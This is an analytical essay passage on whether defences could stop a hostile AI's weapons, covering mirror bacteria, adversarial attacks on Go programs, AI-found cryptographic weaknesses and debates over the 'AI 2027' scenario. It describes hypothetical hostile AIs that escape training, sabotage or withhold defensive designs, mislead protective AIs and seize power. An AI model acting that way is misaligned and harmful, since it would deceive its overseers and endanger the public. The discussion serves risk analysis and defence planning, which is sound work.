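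Other scientists doubt that the danger is so great. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop. Participants said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing, that experts disagreed about how such cells would fare in nature, and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating them. Nobody can resolve the disagreement by releasing the organism. Adamala and colleagues say that their analysis is uncertain, and they do not claim to have shown that no defence is possible.

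Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, give a range of ten to 30 years. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Both estimates are for human research at roughly its present pace, and AI could shorten the time.

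If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would be a case in which defenders knew of a weapon many years ahead and still had no adequate counter. Knowing early is still useful, because people can act before the organism exists. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create one, even with built-in safeguards, since someone could later remove them. That protects against careless or curious scientists, who have little to gain from the project. A hostile AI would not be bound by the recommendation, and if it did not depend on living things, it would have less reason than any human attacker to fear the consequences.

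### What defenders can change

Whether a weapon can be stopped seldom depends on the weapon alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe define each offence-defence balance for a particular aim, form of conflict and set of opponents. Mountains and oceans can make an invasion harder, and an attacker that could easily seize half a country may be unable to hold all of it. A disease that would devastate a crowded city with no hospitals may do much less harm where people live far apart and doctors notice the first cases. However, a hostile AI could choose aims and targets that suit its weapon, so these differences help a defender only if they rule out most of the AI's good options.

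Defenders can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom uses the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. For instance, he would discourage research that makes bomb material easier to produce and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This works against a weapon whose counter is slow or expensive to develop, because the defender gains the years it needs, but not if attackers would still have the advantage after every possible protection had been developed. It also requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous, and a hostile AI working in secret would not follow the preferred order.

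Nuclear weapons show that people can sometimes live with a weapon they cannot reliably stop. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, although no country could block a large attack. This is partly because the material needed to make them is scarce and governments watch for it. Also, as Bostrom describes, by the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after being attacked, largely because they had missile submarines that an enemy could not expect to find. But scarcity would not restrain a hostile AI whose weapon needed only common materials, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter one that feared losing nothing.

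## Evidence from attacks that AI has found in games, software and cryptography

Nobody has built an easy nuke or a mirror bacterium, so the claim that some weapons have no adequate defence rests mostly on reasoning. AI systems have already found attacks that defenders could not stop at the time, in the board game Go, cryptography and software. The stakes were far lower, but researchers could see how the attacks succeeded and how the defenders responded.

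### A poor Go player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, played far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes other programs trained solely to beat it.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking programs, called adversaries, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could plan by checking what KataGo's network would do in any position, but they could not read the network's parameters.

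Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then prohibited KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

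The team trained a second adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play far better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

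Human amateurs beat the adversary, which defeats KataGo only by exploiting a weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned how to exploit it from records of the games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. KataGo had been popular with professionals since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

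These results support LeCun's claim that a machine built only to destroy one opponent can beat it, even if that opponent is more capable. LeCun assumed that both machines had equal computing, and the adversary needed only about a seventh as much as its opponent. But the adversary also had a copy of its opponent to practise against. If a hostile AI were an escaped copy of a known model, the model's developers would still have the original and could train a protective AI against it. They could not do that with a system that somebody had built in secret, or one that had changed a lot since its escape.

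The same results show how a protective AI could lose to a hostile AI that was worse at nearly everything but found the right weakness. Finding one would be easier if the protective AI were a product that anybody could query. Having several protective AIs, as Bengio proposes, might not help much if they all shared the weakness. For example, people have used the ring trick to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, all strong Go programs from other developers.

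### Defences that stopped only the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against an updated KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games against the updated KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the trick.

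In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would withstand attack. In one experiment, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 per cent of games, but the next attacker generally found another variation of the attack. The team also trained a new attacker that had never played any of the earlier defenders.

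| Go program | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 14% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo at the end of 2023, trained on the ring trick | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Program after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds, against the fresh attacker | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
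| Program after nine rounds, against the fresh attacker | under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

The attacker in the second row, which did not use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from taking the stones it needed. The last row is the most encouraging for defenders, because the program looked further ahead and defeated an attack that took few resources. But the attacker in the third row often won even against a program that looked much further ahead.

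KataGo's developer had suggested that the problem might come from its type of neural network, which analyses the board by combining information from small local areas. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong Go program that used a different type, a vision transformer. It lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker that used rings, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The team now suspects that the cause is training a program only on games against itself, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

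In all this work, learning to resist a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that learning from a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect a Go program completely. They also point out that their programs did not change while the attackers studied them, and that a defender able to change during the contest could be harder to beat. A protective AI could probably change in this way. But the Go programs learned about each new trick by losing to it, so a protective AI could improve this way only if it survived its first defeats.

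### The lattice results of November 2026

In cryptography, the weakness can be in the mathematics that both sides depend on, rather than in one side's way of playing, as it was in Go. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find mathematical flaws in encryption methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. Another worked on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a key, but neither attack affected any system in use.

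A larger set of results, from an internal Claude model, followed on 30 November. They concern *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key methods the internet has long relied on. The United States has therefore standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. They use *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make the methods more efficient but may also help an attacker.

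Claude found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. If the number of structured parts in the problem stays fixed and each part has size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is much slower growth than the exponential growth cryptographers hope for. For example, if the exponent is log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹, while an attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

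The real attack has a far larger exponent. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The panel estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer and are still impractical. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts, so the slow growth of the attack's cost with *n* does not directly weaken them.

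Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the American standards, announced on 3 December that it likewise remained confident in them (NIST, 2026).

CIRG nevertheless expects others to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards at the highest security level they can manage, and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even if some are less efficient. This advice also helps against unknown attacks, because one discovery is less likely to break two unrelated methods.

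### Two companies and an unpublished weakness

A more worrying warning came in the same week, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum methods at once. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto that a warning of this kind was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

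Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the government promptly and privately, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The findings are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

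Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected encryption methods, but outsiders began to guess within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA told operators to look for the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which provide security with short keys, but let them keep RSA and a larger elliptic curve for now. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

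*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects remarks from several other people, which don't settle the matter. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

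Defenders cannot easily avoid giving such clues. Operators need to know which methods to replace in order to protect themselves, and attackers can learn from the same list where to look. Even without any details, an attacker who knows that a weakness exists can search for it with much more confidence.

The episode partly supports the argument that the best-equipped developers usually come first. Two of the leading companies found the weaknesses, and they chose to warn the authorities. But they may not have been the first to find them. Soghoian observes that only people with access to secret files know whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses and kept quiet, as GCHQ and IBM once did with other discoveries. The companies also note in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

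### How long it takes to replace the world's encryption

Discovering these weaknesses has not yet made the defenders safe, because most of them are still using the weak methods.

Before the recent warnings, the NSA had a later schedule for the systems it oversees. According to OODA Loop, traditional network equipment, such as routers, was to switch by 2030, and browsers, servers and cloud services by 2033. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migrations several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

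Some of the work is quick. To keep new messages secret, the two ends of a connection can use a post-quantum method as soon as both support it, and much software already does. Valsorda says proving identity is harder, because a system remains open to forgery while it trusts even one certificate that depends on a weak method. Soghoian compares the task with fixing software that could not handle the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that programmers had then, and fears that rushed changes will knock important systems offline.

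A faster migration leaves a hostile party less time to find such a weakness. If the party works independently and finds one at an average rate of 0.1 per year, it has roughly a 5 per cent chance of doing so during a six-month migration and a 45 per cent chance during a six-year one. At a rate of one per year, the chances are 39 per cent and more than 99 per cent. The higher rate may be closer to the truth, since two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same thing. Even after finding a weakness, the hostile party may need a great deal of computing to exploit it.

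### Attacks on simulated company networks

Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in software rather than in mathematics, and AI systems have become much better at these attacks too. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could, by itself, find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, including major encryption libraries.

The most demanding public test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks used to measure how far an attack gets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both models did original security research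 to break in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had taken over even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with such attacks, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Most importantly, the network had no active defenders, so nobody was watching for intruders or cutting off compromised machines. The test therefore shows that good protections can fail without active defenders, but not how the models would do against a protective AI, which would be an active defender.

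Real attacks in the autumn of 2026 were much less sophisticated but far more numerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, according to the CyberScoop article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

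The two British findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. Criminals with cheap models mostly repeat known methods, which good practice defends against. In the institute's test, some of the strongest models in existence got through a network whose builders had followed good practice. If cheap models acquire the same skill in a year or two, as the falling cost of AI suggests, good practice will stop a smaller share of attacks than it does now.

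### First access for defenders and slow repairs

Developers can help defenders by giving them access to a new model's abilities before attackers get them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic described releasing one underlying model in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while organisations that work in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Defenders can then search their own software for flaws using abilities that attackers should not have. The advantage lasts until somebody steals the model, gets round the safeguards or builds an equally good one.

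Finding a flaw first helps a defender only if people repair it. The software's maker has to write and test a repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones that didn't have the repair. A published repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

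Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws assumed that the defender repairs everything it finds. Suppose instead that operators have installed only a share *r* of the repairs when the attack comes. If each side spends *x* units of effort searching for the ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have

*S* = *x* × (1 − *r* × *x*/10)

usable ones. If *r* is 1, this is the original model, and the number eventually falls to zero. If *r* is 0.8, two usable flaws remain at the end. If *r* is 0.5, the number rises all the way to five. More searching by both sides then helps the attacker from beginning to end, and the later stage that was supposed to favour the defender never arrives. A protective AI that was brilliant at finding flaws could therefore make things worse, if its discoveries encouraged attackers to search harder and its users were slow to install the repairs.

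### How far the evidence applies to physical weapons

Defenders have big advantages in software that they would lack against a physical weapon. They can often write and distribute a repair within days. They also usually survive a failure. A company can restore its files from a backup after an attack. Wang and colleagues sent KataGo's developer records of games it had lost, which became training material. Defenders cannot learn from their failures if the first one kills the people who would have improved the defence.

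But attackers have advantages in software too. The adversary could play unlimited games against KataGo, and a program that breaks into a simulated network gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked. An AI designing a pathogen could not practise on a copy of the human population and would have to wait for experiments in living things. The speed at which AI has found attacks on software and mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon it could find a physical weapon, and probably makes the danger look closer than it is.

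The Go results apply more widely because they concern the defender itself. Any protective AI that learned from experience might have a blind spot its makers had never noticed. A hostile AI might exploit that blind spot by showing the protective AI misleading data, for instance about an outbreak, as well as by attacking its software.

Some failures in software are permanent too. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption will protect future messages but not the copies an eavesdropper already has.

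## Defences that do not depend on knowing the weapon

In most of these cases, defenders developed a fix only after somebody had found the attack. A protective AI that might not survive the first attack needs defences already in place that work against weapons nobody foresaw. Premise 4 of the objection is that no such defence will stop the attack.

General defences guard the routes to a target, which are far fewer than the weapons that could use them. Thousands of pathogens might spread through the air, but each has to get from one person's lungs to another's. An attack on a waterworks' computers has to arrive over a network, on a device that somebody plugs in, or through a person with access. A defender can guard a route without identifying the weapons, provided the defence acts on something that every weapon using the route has in common. An air filter catches particles because of their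 size and motion, whatever genes they carry. By contrast, a vaccine trains the body to recognise particular molecules, so it may be useless against a pathogen that lacks them.

*The four pillars*, a plan for defence against engineered pathogens, argues that lists of known threats are not enough against a creative enemy. Soviet weapons scientists tried to combine smallpox with Ebola, engineered a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotic, and altered pathogens to turn the victim's immune system against the body. The United States has nevertheless spent most of its budget for such defences on a "one bug, one drug" approach. According to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, each drug or vaccine needs its own development programme, which often takes years and can cost billions of dollars. Research described in the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) suggests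 that most antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria, but a filter would catch a mirror bacterium as easily as an ordinary one of the same size.

A new weapon might get past a guard of this kind by using a route that nobody has thought to guard, or by lacking the property that the guard relies on. Particle filters, for instance, do not stop gases. General defences therefore make premise 4 harder to satisfy but do not refute it, because the hostile AI needs a weapon that both gets past the guards and is one the defender has no specific answer to.

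### Filters and germicidal lamps

A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) purifier uses a fan to push air through a dense mat of fibres, where particles stick. Germicidal lamps use ultraviolet (UV) light to damage the genetic material of microbes in passing air. Both reduce the dose people breathe in. If fresh air replaces the air in a room once an hour, a purifier that also cleans the room's air once an hour roughly halves the concentration of germs from a sick person. A purifier that cleans the air five times an hour cuts the concentration to about a sixth of what it would be without the purifier.

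Air filters work very well in laboratories. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* mentions research in which HEPA filters removed up to 99 per cent of the virus that causes COVID-19. Trials in occupied buildings have been disappointing. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes a trial, published in July 2026, that covered 91 English homes and 1,158 residents. Researchers randomly chose 47 homes to receive filters for one winter and found no difference in respiratory infections between the two groups.

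Critics told CIDRAP that the trial had hardly tested clean air. Two of them, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, separately calculated that the filters cleaned the air in each room only once or twice an hour, whereas the American health authorities recommend five times. Staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise, and some residents moved or turned off the machines. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran for at least a fifth of the time. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, replied that it measured how well filters work in real care homes, with all their difficulties. The researchers did not measure air quality, so they cannot tell whether the filters failed to clean the air or the infections spread in some other way, such as by touch.

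UV lamps are quieter and need less cooperation from residents. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested them in four Australian care homes over about two years. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the lamps on, but the difference could easily have been chance. A secondary analysis of the trend over the whole period found a statistically significant reduction of 12 per cent in infections per week. The trial was small, was designed to detect a halving of infections, and had no lamps in bedrooms. A French trial, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, should give a clearer answer. Its 848 lamps all look alike, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the germicidal light.

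None of these trials involved a deadly engineered pathogen, and people would presumably put up with a noisy machine if it might save their lives. But if a weapon spread unnoticed, they would have no reason to turn the machine up until most of them had caught it. Defences against unforeseen weapons have to run through years without an attack, so noise, cost and boredom matter a great deal. Cleaner air also does little against pathogens that travel in food, in water or on insects.

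### Software with a mathematical proof

*Formal verification* can cover every possible input to a program, while testing covers only the inputs that testers try. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Another program checks each step of the proof. Suppose the specification requires a valid key for any outside message to change a pump's settings. If the proof and its assumptions are correct, no message without that key can change them, even one that only a superintelligence would think of.

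The method has been too laborious for most software. Australian researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, but it has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while large commercial systems have tens of millions. AI could make proofs much less laborious, which is one reason Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is optimistic in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects that software makers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in their code, or prove that there are none, before they release it. Sandboxing, which isolates programs from each other so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest, would reduce the amount of code that needs this checking.

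Buterin supports this forecast with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he got the trend from an AI research tool's survey, so it is weak evidence. His stronger argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person, could not write flawless code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence would be much weaker than the pessimists suppose. But a hostile AI needs only one flaw in the software already in use, while the defender has to replace all of that software. An AI less capable than the ones Buterin describes could find a flaw long before anyone finished replacing the software.

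A proof also covers only what is in its specification and assumptions. Buterin accepts that people may fail to specify what they want, though he thinks this matters less for simple requirements such as keeping intruders out of a life-support system. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, suggested that a superintelligence could exploit mistakes in the proof-checking program. A proof can also rest on false assumptions about hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from the side effects of a processor guessing which instructions will come next. A proof that assumed the processor had no such side effects would not have ruled these attacks out. Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can inspect them, which would partly address this problem. Proving that a program carries out an encryption method correctly does not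 help if the method itself is weak, which is the kind of flaw that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026. A newly discovered physical effect or mathematical method could still violate an assumption that everybody had considered safe.

### Dispersal, stockpiles and working offline

Some defences limit what an attack can destroy after it gets through. One is dispersal, which means spreading people, food, factories and records so widely that no single strike reaches them all. If each of 20 settlements independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 88 per cent. Dispersal works best against weapons that affect one place at a time, and helps much less against an organism that spreads through soil and sea or machines that search for survivors.

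Stockpiles can help people survive and keep working while they find out what has happened. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity specialist Andrew Snyder-Beattie recommends elastomeric respirators, which are rubber masks with replaceable filters. One lasts 20 years in storage, works for six months on the same filters and removes about 99 per cent of incoming particles. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes storing them for workers who supply food, health care and other essentials, because a pandemic that keeps those workers at home could kill people who are never infected. The masks protect people only after somebody recognises the danger and hands them out, so a stockpile depends on early detection and could fail against a weapon that is hard to detect.

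Offline fallbacks, such as hand-turned valves, radios and printed instructions, let staff run essential services without computer networks. Even the cleverest network attack cannot disable them, because they do not take commands over a network. Current practice is moving away from such fallbacks. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for its core operations, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI displaces workers. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, which exposed them to attacks they still struggle with.

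Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, which increasingly need AI in turn. If the grid and the data centres stopped at once, engineers might need each to restart the other. A fallback that relied on the protective AI would fail when it was needed, so some of these services need people who can run them without AI and who practise doing so.

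### Buterin and Kokotajlo on "AI 2027"

The fullest debate about whether such defences could stop a superintelligence concerns "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worst ending, a hostile AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and fills the countryside with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

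Buterin accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that only one side gets stronger. In the scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, but everyone except the leading AI defends themselves much as they do today. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

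Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and general strengthening of the immune system one and a half times. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold. In a population without immunity, each case of measles infects about 12 to 18 others. The combined measures would bring that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. But the margin is small. If cleaner air reduced transmission by only a tenth, close to the Australian trial's estimate, the total reduction would be fivefold and each case would still infect two to four others. The comparison is rough, because that trial left bedrooms untreated and Buterin has much better equipment in mind.

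Buterin admits that these measures do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, and that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose. He also names three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control everybody's physical security, be able to disable all the defences by hacking, or persuade people that they need no defences. To guard against such persuasion, he proposes giving people, or at least the main decision-makers, their own AI systems that warn them of manipulation.

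In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence with a company behind it could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully, and he conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario. But he thought a defender six months behind would probably lose when AI was improving so fast, perhaps because the stronger AI would think of a strategy the defender had missed or would sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. Even then, at least one would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

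Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that six months "seems fine", because both rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. Suppose the defender starts installing protection six months after the hostile AI starts preparing its attack, and works at a steady pace. If the attack and the defence each take three years, the defender has finished five-sixths of its work when the attack comes. If each takes one year, it has finished half. If the attack takes only six months to prepare, the defender has installed nothing. Davidson's reply therefore holds for an attacker that needs factories and robots, but not for one that needs only a single laboratory. It also holds better for air filters, each of which helps, than for a defence that is useless until it is complete.

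Davidson's reply does not answer the point about an unforeseen strategy, since the defender could install all its protection on time and still be protected against the wrong attacks. Buterin described a similar danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the worst case was a sudden leap, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing, that would let whoever found it first also find the other improvements first. His case for defence is strongest if progress is gradual enough for the second-best AI to stay close behind the best.

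Kokotajlo and Buterin also have different standards of success. Kokotajlo accepts that general defences could prevent a single strike that ended everything. But he argues that even if France's power grid could resist hacking by a superintelligence, France would still have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. In the terms used above, general defences might let people survive the hostile AI but not contain it.

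### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's other main objection is that hostile AIs might design the filters and sensors. In the scenario's worst ending, the leading companies wrongly believe that their systems are trustworthy. Kokotajlo added in his comments that he imagined them absorbing or crushing their rivals, which the scenario leaves largely open. The AIs could then conspicuously fund protective projects but leave out the ones that would work. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI inventing a filter that stopped every virus except the one it planned to release.

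Davidson thought people could catch an AI that withheld good ideas for defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 best protective projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts listed a brilliant idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that experts could already list good reforms that AI companies have not adopted, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, because malice is hard to distinguish from a difference of opinion. He later granted that the situation would be different if everyone in the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

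A trustworthy protective AI solves only part of this problem. If it is the second-strongest system, many buildings will probably contain equipment designed by the strongest one, and the protective AI would have to find any sabotage by a more capable rival. Simple devices are safer because they are easier to check. An engineer can measure how many particles get through a mask, but may be unable to tell whether a complicated sensor ignores one particular genetic sequence.

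### Barak on relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a hostile leader and an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak expects trustworthy AI systems to keep order if they have far more computing power than hostile ones, just as police and armies now outweigh criminals and terrorists. He stresses that this does not guarantee safety.

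Barak adds that greater intelligence helps defenders as well as attackers, and that the resources needed for an attack may grow faster than the number of victims, which would make killing everyone extremely hard. He also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because he thinks trustworthy systems, as long as they dominate, would discover any dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can impose harsh measures quickly.

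His central claim is right, but North Korea is an awkward example. Two centuries ago, a technology that nobody else understood would have made the country dangerous even to rivals with far more people and land. A hostile AI with an unmatched technology would be dangerous in the same way, and measuring intelligence in units of computing would not reveal the danger. Self-copying weapons are also an exception to the rule about rising costs, because the attacker pays only for the first copies.

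The claim that trustworthy systems would discover every danger first is the weakest part of the argument. In the race model above, a defender that searches ten times as fast as the hostile AI reaches any one technology first about 91 per cent of the time, but reaches all of ten independent technologies first only 39 per cent of the time. At a hundred times the speed, the chance of reaching all ten first rises to about 90 per cent. Domination on the scale Barak wants would therefore help a great deal, provided the trustworthy systems actually search for weapons and people use the warning to build defences.

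### Resilience as a neglected defence

People have often been slow to act on such warnings. Barak himself gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before those delusions became a problem.

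Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider resilience the most neglected part of protection against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast its effects arrive. They think highly capable models will remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making models well behaved or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

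If inventing and deploying a physical weapon is an open-ended task of this kind, people may have years to prepare. But slow institutions delay defences too, and they would delay the defender more than an attacker that does not depend on them. The English care homes received their filters from the researchers, and many still did not run them properly. A hostile AI with its own laboratory would not need that kind of cooperation. A protective AI could design excellent equipment that nobody installs, so Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on reforming institutions is relevant here.

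### Losing in one domain

The "single domain theorem" in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, would limit the value of all these measures if correct. It states that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in just one domain and victory there is sufficient for takeover. Even excellent air filters would not help in one hypothetical example, in which an AI escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon once and threatens to fire again.

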